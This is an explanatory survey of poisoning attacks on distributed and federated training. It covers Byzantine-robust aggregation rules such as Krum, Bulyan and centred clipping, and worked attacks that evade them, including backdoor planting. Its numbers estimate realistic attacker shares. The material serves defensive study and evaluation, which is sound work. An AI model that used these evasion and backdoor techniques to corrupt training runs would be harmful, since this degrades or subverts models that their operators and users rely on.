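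This reply justifies small changes as a test but not as a goal. A failure is informative, but a pass is little evidence that a classifier will withstand an attacker who crops or rotates the image, because robustness to one kind of change carries over so poorly to others. The rise from 47% to 74% on CIFAR-10 is real progress on a well-defined problem, but it may have improved safety rather little. Biggio and colleagues had started with a more realistic case, malware writers who can add content to a PDF but cannot remove any without breaking it. Those attackers had a motive, and their situation limited what they could change. Attackers of image classifiers clearly had the means, since Carlini and Wagner's attacks took no more than a few minutes per image in 2016, but their motive is much harder to find.

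## Distributed training: tolerating workers that send false updates

An attacker who takes part in training can change the model itself, while one who attacks a finished classifier can only change its inputs. Large models are trained on many machines, and any of them could be used to attack the training. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) asked how training can succeed when some of those machines send false results.

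Blanchard and colleagues were motivated more by the needs of industry than by crime. Datasets and models had outgrown single computers, and Google reportedly used 16,000 processors to train an image classifier in 2012. With that many processors, some will crash, stall, miscalculate or draw on a biased sample of the data. The researchers designed for the worst case, a Byzantine worker, which may send anything, whether through a fault or malice. (The name comes from a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport and colleagues about generals who must agree on a plan although some are traitors.) A rule that tolerates Byzantine workers also tolerates ordinary bugs, so this research could be useful even if nobody ever attacked a training run.

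### Where a training pipeline requires trust

A company that trains a model on its own cluster usually controls every machine involved. *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues, 2026) surveys pipelines that extend well beyond a single cluster. A hospital or a factory sensor may supply the data, and a local device may train on it. A gateway then collects results from many devices and passes them to a cloud server, which combines them.

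Each hand-over requires trust. The device relies on the data supplier for true records and labels. The server relies on the device to do the calculation honestly and on the gateway to pass it on unaltered. The devices rely on the server to send back the real model. Encryption helps with only part of this. *Trustworthy Distributed AI Systems* (Wei and Liu, 2024) points out that a device normally works on unencrypted data, so an intruder there can alter the result before the device encrypts it. The server then receives an authentic message with false content.

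Research on the problem mostly assumes a parameter server, a central machine that holds the model's parameters. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. The server sends the current parameters $x_t$ to all $n$ workers.
2. Each worker uses its own share of the data to estimate the gradient of the model's error, here with respect to the parameters instead of the input.
3. The workers send their estimates, $V_1$ to $V_n$, to the server.
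4. The server combines them with an aggregation rule $F$ and moves the parameters a small step, of size $\gamma_t$, in the opposite direction:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \gamma_t \cdot F(V_1, \ldots, V_n)$$

Blanchard and colleagues assume that the server is reliable. Operators of trusted clusters can do without a permanent server by using AllReduce, in which the machines combine their updates among themselves. But Dang and colleagues note that the machines must still authenticate one another and cope with faulty members.

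An older remedy for unreliable machines is to have several of them do the same work and compare the answers. Distributed training is meant to divide the work, so duplicating it would defeat the purpose. The machines could instead vote on each update, but none could tell whether another had calculated its update from real data. The server therefore has to judge the updates by their values alone.

### One worker can control the average

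The usual aggregation rule in 2017 was the average or a variant of it. Blanchard and colleagues proved that a single Byzantine worker can make any such rule return whatever he likes. (The attacker here is whoever controls the worker.)

Suppose the rule is a weighted sum, $F = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i V_i$, in which no weight is zero. For the plain average, every $\lambda_i$ is $1/n$. Let $U$ be the result the attacker wants, and let him control worker $n$. He sends

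$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n} U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_n} V_i$$

The server multiplies this by $\lambda_n$, which gives $U$ minus the weighted sum of the other workers' updates. It then adds that sum back to get $U$, which completes the proof.

If four honest workers send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4 and the attacker wants the average of all five updates to be −5, he sends −29.4. The proof assumes that he knows the other updates, but he doesn't need to know them exactly, because an error of 1 in his guess at their total moves the average by only 0.2. Changing the weights doesn't help either, unless the server knows which worker to give a weight of zero.

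### Krum

An obvious improvement is to select the update with the smallest total squared distance to the others. This works against one attacker but not against two. For example, if five honest workers send 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4, one attacker can send −100 to drag the average of all the updates far from the honest ones. A second attacker then sends −15.8, which is that average. The second attacker's squared distances to the other six updates add up to about 8,500, while every honest worker's add up to more than 10,400, so the server selects the second attacker's update.

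Blanchard and colleagues' rule, Krum, avoids this by ignoring updates that are far from the others. To tolerate $f$ Byzantine workers out of $n$, the server scores each update by adding up the squared distances to its $n - f - 2$ nearest neighbours, then uses only the update with the lowest score. Krum requires $n > 2f + 2$, so tolerating two attackers takes at least seven workers.

If the two attackers each send −10, the average of the seven updates is about −2.13 and the model moves the wrong way. Krum counts three neighbours for each update:

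| Update | Three nearest neighbours | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 1.0, 0.7, 1.1 | 0.09 |
| 1.0 | 0.9, 1.1, 0.7 | 0.11 |
| 1.1 | 1.0, 0.9, 1.4 | 0.14 |
| 1.4 | 1.1, 1.0, 0.9 | 0.50 |
| −10 (each) | the other −10, 0.7, 0.9 | 233.30 |

Krum picks 0.9, which is close to the honest workers' mean of 1.02. Each attacker's update has one neighbour at distance zero, but the other two neighbours Krum counts are honest updates, which are far away.

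Krum also comes with a proof that its choice points, on average, in roughly the right direction. The proof needs the honest updates to be independent and identically distributed, meaning that all honest workers draw at random from the same source, and to centre on the true gradient $g$. It also needs them to lie close together:

$$\eta(n,f)\,\sqrt{d}\,\sigma < \lVert g \rVert, \qquad \eta(n,f) = \sqrt{2\left(n-f+\frac{f(n-f-2)+f^2(n-f-1)}{n-2f-2}\right)}$$

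Here $d$ is the number of parameters, $\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$ is the spread of the honest updates (their typical distance from the true gradient), and $\lVert g \rVert$ is the gradient's length. For seven workers and two attackers, $\eta$ is about 7.3. The honest updates above would need a spread of less than about 0.14, but theirs is about 0.26, so the guarantee did not cover the example, even though Krum did well in it. For 25 workers and 11 attackers, $\eta$ is about 59, so the spread would have to be less than about a fifty-ninth of the gradient's length. Workers can reduce the spread by using more data for each update, but a hundred times as much data reduces it only tenfold.

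The proof also assumes that the attacker controls whole workers. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2018) considers an attacker who tampers with the network and corrupts a few numbers in every message. Every message is then partly corrupt, so any rule that returns one of the received updates can fail, and the paper proves this for Krum. Taking the median of each parameter separately still works if fewer than half of the values for each parameter are corrupt.

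### Attacks that stay within the honest spread

If both attackers send 0.75 instead of −10, their updates don't look suspicious, because 0.75 lies between two honest updates. Each attacker's nearest neighbours are now the other attacker, at distance zero, and the honest updates 0.7 and 0.9, which gives a score of only 0.025. Krum picks 0.75, which is further from the honest mean of 1.02 than the plain average of 0.94.

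One such round does little harm, because the model still moves in the right direction, just a quarter more slowly than it should. But from 2018, several teams found ways to do serious damage with false updates that stay within the spread of honest ones.

The first team, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, included two of Krum's designers. Their paper, *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018), argued that a proof of convergence is not enough, because training can converge to a useless model. Their attack exploits the very large number of parameters in a large model. Suppose a model has a million parameters, and honest updates vary independently by one standard deviation in each. Two honest updates then differ by a squared distance of about two million, but the average honest update is at a squared distance of only about one million from each of them. An attacker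 can therefore start from the average and use the other million to shift a single parameter by 1,000 standard deviations, while staying about as close to the honest updates as they are to each other.

They also proposed a remedy, Bulyan, that checks every parameter separately. The server runs Krum, sets the chosen update aside as a candidate, and repeats this on the rest until it has $n - 2f$ candidates. Then, for each parameter, it averages the $n - 4f$ candidate values nearest to the median, which stops a single absurd value from getting through. However, Bulyan needs at least $4f + 3$ workers, so tolerating two attackers takes eleven workers instead of seven.

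*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) describes an attack that changes every parameter a little, always in the same direction, rather than changing one parameter a lot, as the earlier attack did. Researchers in the field, including Bulyan's designers, had assumed that real damage requires a large change to at least one parameter.

The attackers work out how far they can move their values from the mean by counting how many honest workers they need for a majority. With 24 attackers among 50 workers, a majority is 26, so they need two. In a normal distribution, 2 in 50 values lie more than 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so the attackers all send the value at that point. If two honest workers send even higher values, the attackers' value becomes the median. On average only one of the 26 honest workers will, so the attackers' value won't be the median for every parameter,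 but it will be close. The attackers don't need to see anyone else's updates, because they can estimate the mean and the spread from their own data.

The same updates also defeat Krum. If every parameter varies independently with variance $\sigma^2$, the squared distance between two honest updates is about $2d\sigma^2$. An update that lies one standard deviation from the mean in every parameter is just as far from an honest one, because its own shift contributes $d\sigma^2$ and the honest worker's noise contributes another $d\sigma^2$. The attackers also send identical updates, and the zero distance between these lowers their scores below everyone else's. Bulyan combines Krum with a trimmed average, so an attack that defeats both can be expected to defeat Bulyan too.

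Baruch and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 51 workers, using a small network that reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack. In one experiment, a fifth of the workers tried to ruin the model by shifting every parameter by one standard deviation. In another, 12 attackers used shifts of at most 0.2 standard deviations to plant a backdoor that would give any picture with a bright square in its top left corner a label they chose. Bulyan's guarantee covers up to 12 attackers among 51 workers, so this attack stayed within the defence's threat model.

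| Aggregation rule | Accuracy after sabotage (59.6% without) | Pictures with the square that got the attackers' label |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | about 43% | 7.3% |
| Trimmed mean | about 33% | 80.7% |
| Bulyan | about 29% | 84.3% |
| Krum | about 20% | 95.1% |

Plain averaging came out best in both columns, because it dilutes the attackers' shift among all the honest updates. But servers can't safely go back to it, since one worker could control the average completely by sending −29.4. Baruch and colleagues suggest that attackers could have one worker do this in case the server uses the average, while the others attack the robust rules. Averaging was also vulnerable to the backdoor, which worked every time against it in another experiment with handwritten digits and larger shifts.

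In *Fall of Empires*, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) found a similar weakness by asking what a robust rule should guarantee. Earlier proofs mostly guaranteed that the combined update lies within a certain distance of the true gradient. But training only makes progress if the update points the right way, meaning its inner product with the true gradient must not be negative. When the gradient is short, an update can be close to it and still point in the opposite direction.

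In the paper's smallest example, three honest workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which have a mean of 0.1. Two attackers send −4 and −2, and the median of all five values becomes −0.1, which has the wrong sign. Large values would fail against Krum, so the attackers send a small multiple of the honest average with its sign reversed. In the experiments with 25 workers, the attack needed 12 attackers against the median and 11 against Krum. This opponent is much stronger than the one in *A Little Is Enough*, because it controls close to half of the workers and knows the true gradient.

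A model becomes easier to sabotage as training nears its goal, because the true gradient shrinks towards zero while the variation among honest workers' estimates does not. Xie and colleagues proved that with 12 attackers among 25 workers, the median can point the wrong way once the gradient in every parameter is below about 0.29 standard deviations of those estimates.

Xie and colleagues stress that they did not find the earlier proofs wrong. Krum's proof does guarantee a correct direction, but only when the spread among honest workers' updates is tiny compared with the gradient, which stops being true as the gradient shrinks. A proof therefore makes a defence credible only where its assumptions hold, and somebody has to check whether they do. Here the attacks provided that check, even though they involved no new kind of interference, since the Byzantine model already allowed attackers to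 send anything.

### Using past updates

All these aggregation rules use only the current round's updates. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) proved in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* that any such rule leaves some error, however long training lasts.

Two situations show why the server should remember which worker sent each update. In the first, all 100 workers are honest, and in each round every worker sends 10 with a probability of 10% and 0 otherwise, so the true mean is 1. In the second, 90 honest workers always send 0 and ten attackers always send 10, so the right answer is 0. In both, the server receives about ten 10s and ninety 0s in every round. Any estimate based only on these values is off by at least 0.5 in one of the two situations, and more rounds don't help. A server that remembers who sent what can distinguish them, because the 10s come from different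 workers each time in the first situation and from the same ten in the second.

If a fraction $\delta$ of the workers is Byzantine and honest updates have variance $\sigma^2$, the remaining error is at least proportional to $\delta\sigma^2/\mu$, where $\mu$ measures how sharply the error curves around the best parameters. This minimum error is larger when the surface is flatter. The result covers the median, the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan, as well as future rules of the same type, so researchers don't need to break each new rule separately.

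The remedy is fairly simple. Each honest worker sends a running average of its own updates instead of the latest one:

$$m_{t,i} = (1-\beta)\, g_i(x_{t-1}) + \beta\, m_{t-1,i}$$

Here $g_i(x_{t-1})$ is worker $i$'s new gradient estimate and $m_{t-1,i}$ is what it sent last time. With $\beta = 0.9$, each worker sends an average of roughly its last ten estimates. Honest errors are independent from round to round, so they largely cancel, and the spread among honest workers falls to about a third. An attacker's pushes don't cancel if they are always in the same direction. In the seven-worker example, the spread would fall from 0.26 to about 0.08, and 0.75 would lie more than three standard deviations from the mean instead of one.

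Karimireddy and colleagues combined this with a new aggregation rule, centred clipping. The server starts from its previous result $v$ and lets each update $x_i$ pull it by at most a fixed distance $\tau$:

$$v_{\text{new}} = v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - v)\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert x_i - v\rVert}\right)$$

If $v$ is 1.0 and $\tau$ is 0.5, an attacker who sends −10 has no more influence than one who sends 0.5. The seven workers' result is then about 0.87 when the attackers send −10 and 0.94 when they send 0.75.

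In tests on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, running averages generally improved every rule. Centred clipping with running averages performed almost as well as training without attackers, even against the attacks of Baruch and Xie. Those attacks were designed to beat older rules, however, so the tests were not adaptive. The case that the defence withstands adaptive attacks rests on a proof that the error keeps shrinking as training goes on, whatever the attackers send. But for centred clipping the proof covers at most 10% Byzantine workers, and the tests used 20% or more, so only the experiments support the defence in that range.

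A more important limit is that the method assumes the same workers are Byzantine throughout. Karimireddy and colleagues show that if attackers can take over different workers in each round, the unavoidable error returns for every possible rule, with or without memory. The earlier papers by Xie and colleagues had allowed attackers to do this. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance so that nobody can pose as someone else, which is easy in a data centre but harder with a million phones.

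In 2018, before the 2019 attacks, Dan Alistarh and colleagues had already published a method that tracks workers across rounds, but it only works for convex problems, which rules out neural networks. The attacks showed that other defences also need to remember earlier rounds, and researchers proved this after studying closely how the attacks worked.

### MultiKrum and the limits of any rule

Krum keeps only one update, which wastes most of the honest workers' work. Its designers mentioned a variant, MultiKrum, which averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores, but they did not analyse it. Practitioners came to prefer MultiKrum because it performed better in experiments. Nine years after Krum appeared, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, gave what they describe as the first proof that MultiKrum is robust.

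Here is how the rules compare in the seven-worker example, where the honest mean is 1.02:

| Rule | Attackers send −10 | Attackers send 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | −2.13 | 0.94 |
| Median | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Krum | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| MultiKrum (best five) | 1.02 | 0.82 |
| Centred clipping ($v = 1.0$, $\tau = 0.5$) | 0.87 | 0.94 |

(Bulyan is missing because it can't handle two attackers among seven workers.)

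No rule should be judged by two attacks on one set of numbers. Bareilles and colleagues therefore define a robustness coefficient that covers the worst case:

$$\kappa^{\star}(F) = \sup_{x_1,\ldots,x_n,\;S} \frac{\lVert F(x_1,\ldots,x_n) - \bar{x}_S \rVert^2}{\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\lVert x_i-\bar{x}_S\rVert^2}$$

$S$ is any group of $n - f$ workers who might be the honest ones, and $\bar{x}_S$ is the mean of their updates. The coefficient is the largest possible ratio, over all updates and all choices of honest group, of the rule's squared error to the variance of the honest updates. When Krum picks 0.75 in the example, the ratio is about 1.4. For seven workers and two attackers, Krum's coefficient is at least 1.5.

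No aggregation rule can bring the coefficient below $f/(n-2f)$. To see why, suppose five workers send 0 and two send 1. If the two are the attackers, all honest workers agree on 0, so a robust rule must return 0. But the attackers might be two of the workers that sent 0. Then the honest updates are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, with a mean of 0.4 and a variance of 0.24. The server has received the same numbers, so it still returns 0. The ratio of squared error to variance is 0.16/0.24, or two thirds, which equals $f/(n-2f)$ for $n=7$ and $f=2$. The bound grows quickly as the attackers approach half of the workers. With 25 workers, it is a third for 5 attackers and 3.7 for 11.

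For 25 workers and 5 attackers, the new bounds put Krum's coefficient between 1.5 and 7.8, and MultiKrum's between 1.3 and 4.4 if it averages 20 updates. MultiKrum has the better guarantee, but the ranges overlap, so this doesn't prove that it is more robust. The upper figures are many times the minimum of a third, so either better rules exist or the bounds are still loose. Because both rules use updates from only one round at a time, both are subject to the permanent error that Karimireddy and colleagues proved.

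A model's size also limits how much poisoning it can tolerate. *The poison of dimensionality* (Hoang, 2024) studies linear and logistic regression with the geometric median or a clipped mean as the aggregation rule. Under assumptions about random honest data, poisoners can manipulate such a model arbitrarily once it has at least $169\,H^2/P^2$ parameters, where $H$ is the number of honest data points and $P$ the number of poisoned ones. That threshold is 16,900 parameters with ten honest points for every poisoned one, and 1.69 million with a hundred. Neural networks are often much larger than that, though the theorem does not cover them.

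### When honest workers disagree

The limits on error all grow as honest workers' updates differ more from one another. An operator who owns the data can reduce these differences by distributing the data among workers at random. But when the workers are phones, hospitals or factories, each already holds different data. Dang and colleagues point out that honest updates may then look like outliers, which makes false ones harder to find.

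Robust rules can do harm when nobody attacks. Suppose an odd number of honest workers each send +1 or −1 with equal probability. The true mean is 0, but the median and Krum can only return +1 or −1. Karimireddy and colleagues found the same problem in a more realistic test. They trained a model on handwritten digits with 16 honest workers, making each digit half as common as the one before. With median-based rules, accuracy never exceeded 75%, the share of the two most common digits, because the model had learned to recognise only those two. Centred clipping and the trimmed mean did not have this limit.

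This kind of damage occurs even if deployed systems face no real attackers. For example, a company that uses a median to keep saboteurs out of a model trained on its customers' phones will also tend to exclude customers whose data are unusual.

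## Federated learning in production: how much harm poisoning does

Whether defences against poisoning are worth their drawbacks depends on how much harm attackers would otherwise do. Early experiments suggested a great deal, but they let the attacker control a fifth or more of the devices, which is nearly impossible in a network of a billion phones. When attackers control a more plausible share, they do little damage to a model's overall accuracy, provided the server limits the size of each update, though the evidence on backdoors is less reassuring.

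### How federated learning works

Federated learning trains a shared model on data that stays on many users' devices or within organisations. Google introduced the method and uses it to predict the next word on Gboard, its phone keyboard. Apple uses it for speech recognition in Siri, and the Chinese bank WeBank uses it to predict credit risk.

Training proceeds in rounds, much as in the previous section, with participants called clients in place of the workers. In the standard procedure, FedAvg, each client trains the model for a few passes over its own data and sends back the changes, which the server averages. In a simpler version, FedSGD, each client sends a single gradient, as the workers did, and the model learns more slowly.

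*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two forms of federated learning. Cross-device learning involves from a few thousand to billions of clients, typically phones. The server picks a small fraction of them in each round, and some of those drop out because of poor connections. Cross-silo learning involves between 2 and 100 organisations, such as banks or hospitals, and all of them take part in every round.

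### Attacks with a fifth of the clients

The best-known evidence that poisoning is dangerous in federated learning comes from Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*. They attacked the aggregation rules Krum, the median and the trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values of each parameter and averages the rest. In each round, the attackers estimate whether each parameter is about to rise or fall, then push it the other way.

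Attackers exploit the trimmed mean by sending values just beyond the honest ones. Suppose five honest clients send 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4, and two attackers who want a lower result each send 0.6. The server drops the two lowest values, which are both false, but also the two highest, 1.1 and 1.4, which are honest. The result is 0.87 instead of the honest mean of 1.02. Attackers exploit Krum by all sending nearly the same false model, after searching for the largest false step that Krum would still select.

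For a neural network trained on handwritten digits, Fang and colleagues measured these error rates:

| Rule | No attack | Attackers know only their own clients' data and models | Attackers know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 11% | 75% | 77% |
| Trimmed mean | 6% | 14% | 23% |
| Median | 6% | 28% | 32% |

On pictures of clothing in ten categories, Krum's error rate reached 90%, which is no better than guessing.

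These attackers controlled 20 of the 100 clients, and all 100 took part in every round. Krum is supposed to tolerate that share of attackers, so the experiment is good evidence that the rule can fail under the conditions it was designed for, as Baruch's attack also showed. The experiment did not test whether anyone could gain control of a fifth of the clients in a real system.

### What it takes to compromise a phone

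Research on leading poisoning attacks assumed that up to 25% of clients were compromised, and research on leading defences assumed up to 50%. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that nobody could compromise that many in a large cross-device system. Gboard has about a billion installations, so 25% would be 250 million Android phones. The researchers estimate that a cheap phone costs $25, so buying that many would cost more than $6 billion.

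An attacker could instead rent a network of hacked phones or break into a popular app, but would then have to avoid malware scanners and pay engineers to keep up with changes in the training software. Anyone with that much control over people's phones could make money more directly, for example through bank fraud. An insider at the app's maker who could reach that many phones would probably control the server too, and then no aggregation rule would help.

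They classify attackers by whether they can alter updates or only data, whether they can see the current model, and whether they act once or repeatedly. Six of the eight combinations are ruled out as implausible. Anyone who can alter updates has broken into the device, so he can also see the model. Anyone who can see the model would choose the strongest attack available, which is to alter updates repeatedly. An attacker who cannot see the model has no basis for adapting his false data from round to round.

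Two threat models remain:

- In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the data on some devices once, before training starts, and never sees the model. He doesn't need to break into the devices' software, so he might reach up to 0.1% of clients.
- In model poisoning, he takes over devices completely, sees the model whenever the server picks one of them, and sends any update he likes. This is much harder, so he might reach 0.01%.

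For Gboard, those shares are a million phones and 100,000 phones. Buying 100,000 phones would cost about $2.5 million, which a government or a large competitor could easily afford. The percentages are only informed guesses, based on surveys and discussions among specialists. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Google, so they had a good view of production systems, but their employer had an interest in the answer.

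The estimate depends most on the assumption that operators can keep out fake clients. If one computer could pose as thousands of phones, the attacker would not need to buy any. Fang and colleagues had counted fake devices among the attacker's options. Shejwalkar and colleagues reply that a company with millions of fake accounts should fix its device checks before it deploys federated learning. That is sensible advice, but it makes the model's safety depend on those checks.

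### Norm-bounding

They tested a very simple defence called norm-bounding. The server measures the length of each update $\nabla_i$ and shortens it if it exceeds a limit $\tau$, then averages as usual:

$$\nabla_i' = \nabla_i \cdot \min\left(1,\; \frac{\tau}{\lVert \nabla_i \rVert}\right)$$

This is centred clipping with the centre fixed at zero. In the earlier example, four honest workers sent 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4, and one attacker sent −29.4, which brought the average to −5. With a limit of 1.5, the server counts the attacker's update as −1.5, and the average is 0.58, which has the right sign but is about half the honest workers' average.

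Norm-bounding takes about as much computation as plain averaging. Krum and MultiKrum compare every pair of updates, which could mean about 12.5 million comparisons per round in a production system that picks 5,000 clients. Some robust rules also lose accuracy when nobody attacks. In a test on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients, plain averaging, norm-bounding and the trimmed mean all reached 86.6%, while Bulyan reached 81.1% and Krum only 46.9%. Krum's 39.7-point loss is larger than the loss most of the attacks in the study caused.

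### The results at realistic shares

Shejwalkar and colleagues did not rely on old attacks. Their own model poisoning attack trains the model in reverse, to increase its errors, and then searches for the scale at which the false update does most damage to the particular aggregation rule in use. These were therefore adaptive attacks. The paper's introduction gives the following accuracies for plain averaging:

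| Dataset | Clients | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 34,000 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 5,000 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The figures are less precise than they look. In the detailed results for FEMNIST, the loss is only about 2 points from model poisoning and about 5 from data poisoning. For CIFAR-10, 0.01% of 1,000 clients is a tenth of a client, so the figure can only represent an attacker who appears at that rate on average.

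Robust aggregation rules did better, and even with 1% of clients compromised, norm-bounding, MultiKrum and the trimmed mean lost less than one point in most settings. In a long run of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients compromised, norm-bounding lost up to 5 points, while MultiKrum and the trimmed mean lost nothing. But with 10% compromised, the trimmed mean lost more than norm-bounding on FEMNIST.

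An even simpler remedy for data poisoning is to cap the amount of data that a client may use, which removed most of the effect. The attack becomes stronger as each compromised client trains on more false data, and the tests allowed up to 20,000 false examples on FEMNIST, where an honest client has about 20.

For cross-silo learning, the researchers found that data poisoning had no effect even on plain averaging. They did not test model poisoning, because they consider it impractical to break into a bank and stay unnoticed throughout training. Banks and hospitals also sign contracts and would face legal consequences for sabotage. This argument is plausible, but it rests on motives and access. The mathematics offers no reassurance, because one dishonest hospital among ten would be 10% of the clients and would take part in every round.

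### Why one attacker did not ruin the average

Blanchard and colleagues had proved that one worker can make an average come out however he likes. The proof is correct, and plain averaging still did fairly well in these tests. The assumptions behind the results differ as follows:

| | Proof about averages | Fang and colleagues | Shejwalkar and colleagues, FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of false updates | Unlimited | Whatever the robust rule lets through | Unlimited for plain averaging, capped for norm-bounding |
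| Attackers taking part | One in every round | 20 of 100 in every round | 3 or 4 of 34,000, with 50 clients picked per round |
| What attackers know | All other updates | Their own clients' data and models, or everyone's | Their own clients' data and the current model |

Update size does not explain the difference for plain averaging, because the attackers could multiply their updates by a number like 10<sup>20</sup>. Knowledge does not explain it either, because an attacker needs to know the other updates only to steer the average to an exact value, and can wreck a model without knowing any of them.

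The explanation is that compromised clients rarely take part in training. With 0.01% of clients compromised and 50 picked per round, only about one round in 200 includes an attacker, and training lasted 500 rounds. When the server did pick an attacker, the model stopped learning, as expected from the proof.

The choice of measure also made poisoning look less harmful. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared the best accuracy the model reached in any round, with and without an attack, so a model that learned well for 200 rounds and then collapsed would still score well. This is fair if the operator tests every version and keeps the best one, but it would understate the harm if the operator released the last version.

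Plain averaging is therefore much less safe in the largest systems than these tests suggest. If a server picks 5,000 clients per round and 0.01% are compromised, about 39% of rounds will include an attacker, and there is a 99% chance of one appearing within ten rounds. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that picking more clients makes this attack stronger, but they still conclude that plain averaging is highly robust in production. Their evidence is much better support for norm-bounding, which limits the size of each client's update, so one attacker among 5,000 clients has hardly any influence, however often he appears.

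Even the smaller losses may matter commercially. Shejwalkar and colleagues themselves say that a fall in accuracy from 85% to between 78% and 82% is significant for a production service, and hard to detect because the operator doesn't know how accurate the model could have been. By that standard, the 10-point loss on FEMNIST would be serious.

### Fifty defence papers

Four years later, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, reviewed 50 papers on defences against poisoning in federated learning. They identified six common weaknesses in the experiments:

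| Weakness | How common |
|---|---|
| Using MNIST digits, on which attacks do little damage | about 30% of papers |
| Giving all clients the same mixture of data | about 50% |
| Training with the slower FedSGD | about 40% |
| Ignoring the cross-device setting | only 24% tested it |
| Testing against simple attacks | about 40% |
| Reporting only overall accuracy, not accuracy for each client | only 4% reported the latter |

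Most of these make defences look better than they are, but slow training makes attacks look more harmful than they are. In one experiment on MNIST, an attack cut accuracy from 96% to 81% over 2,000 rounds of FedSGD. With FedAvg, the model reached 98% in 50 rounds, and the same attack only reduced accuracy to 96% because it had little time to work.

Khan and colleagues also broke a defence called FLDetector, which predicts each client's next update from its earlier ones and removes clients whose updates differ too much from the prediction. Their attackers calculated the same prediction and added a false component about as large as the usual prediction error. Some attackers escaped detection in all but one of the combinations of dataset, training method and attacker share that Khan and colleagues tested. Testing on a harder dataset would have revealed part of this weakness without a tailored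 attack, because FLDetector caught every attacker using an existing attack on MNIST but none on the harder FEMNIST.

A more basic limitation of FLDetector is that it needs a history for each client. In the FEMNIST tests by Shejwalkar and colleagues, the server selected clients 25,000 times from a pool of 34,000, so the average client took part less than once. The running averages that worked so well with 25 permanent workers would have the same problem with phones.

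In a larger test, Khan and colleagues trained a language model on posts by about 340,000 Stack Overflow users. With plain averaging, compromising 20% of clients badly damaged the model, but compromising a small share had no effect. (They give the threshold as 5% in one place and 2% in another.) The small share probably had no effect because the attack was weak. The server picked 50 clients per round, so with 1% compromised, about 39% of rounds would have included an attacker, who could have sent an enormous update. But the attack they used was tailored to rules such as Krum and the trimmed mean, which would reject such an update. The server also adapted the size of its training steps, which may have weakened the attack further.

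### Backdoors under less ideal conditions

The attacks discussed so far lower a model's overall accuracy. In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead tested six published backdoor attacks on images, text and tables. They used 100 clients, of which 1% to 10% were malicious, and no defence. The server picked ten clients at random in each round.

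Several attacks worked almost perfectly when all clients had similar data, equal computing power and reliable connections. When these conditions varied from client to client, success depended heavily on the attack and the dataset. On hospital records, one attack remained effective and three others did poorly. On shopping records, one attack reached a high success rate only while ruining the model's ordinary accuracy, which an operator would notice. Several attacks still worked well on CIFAR-10, film reviews and news articles.

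So backdoors became less reliable but did not go away. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of random selection, because the two settings, as Chen and colleagues define them, also differ in how uneven the data, devices and connections are. A malicious share of 1% to 10% is also 100 to 1,000 times what Shejwalkar and colleagues thought feasible for an attacker who alters updates.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the importance of random selection with a calculation. If the server picks 10 clients out of 100, they say an attacker must control 71 to have a 99% chance of getting at least four among the ten. That figure treats each pick as independent, as if the server could pick the same client twice in a round. When each client can be picked only once, the answer is 69.

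The correction is small, but the attacker's task in the example is unusually hard. An attacker with only ten clients would still have at least one in about 67% of rounds. A second example gives a 0.001% chance that an attack lasts five rounds, but this is the chance that the server picks one particular client five times in a row. An attacker with ten clients has a 13% chance of having at least one in each of the five rounds.

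### What the platforms offer

Chen and colleagues also compared 14 software platforms for federated learning. They list a defence against poisoning for only three:

| Defence listed | Platforms |
|---|---|
| Krum | IBM FL |
| Krum and Bulyan | Flower |
| Krum, Bulyan and others | FederatedScope (Alibaba) |
| None | TensorFlow Federated (Google), FLUTE (Microsoft), FATE (WeBank), MindSpore Federated (Huawei), PySyft (OpenMined), FedLearner (ByteDance), PaddleFL (Baidu), FedScale, FedML, FedLab, PFLlib |

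The table makes real systems look more exposed than they are. Chen and colleagues class six of the platforms only as research simulators, including Flower and five of the eleven without a defence. Nine of those eleven offer differential privacy, which adds noise so that a model reveals little about any one person. Common versions of it in federated learning first cap the length of each client's update, as norm-bounding does. Some of these platforms may therefore provide norm-bounding, the most useful defence, as part of differential privacy.

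The three platforms that list defences all offer Krum, the rule that lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 40 points even without an attack. A developer looking for protection against poisoning may therefore find a rule that greatly reduces accuracy more easily than one that reduces it less.

### Reasons to stay worried

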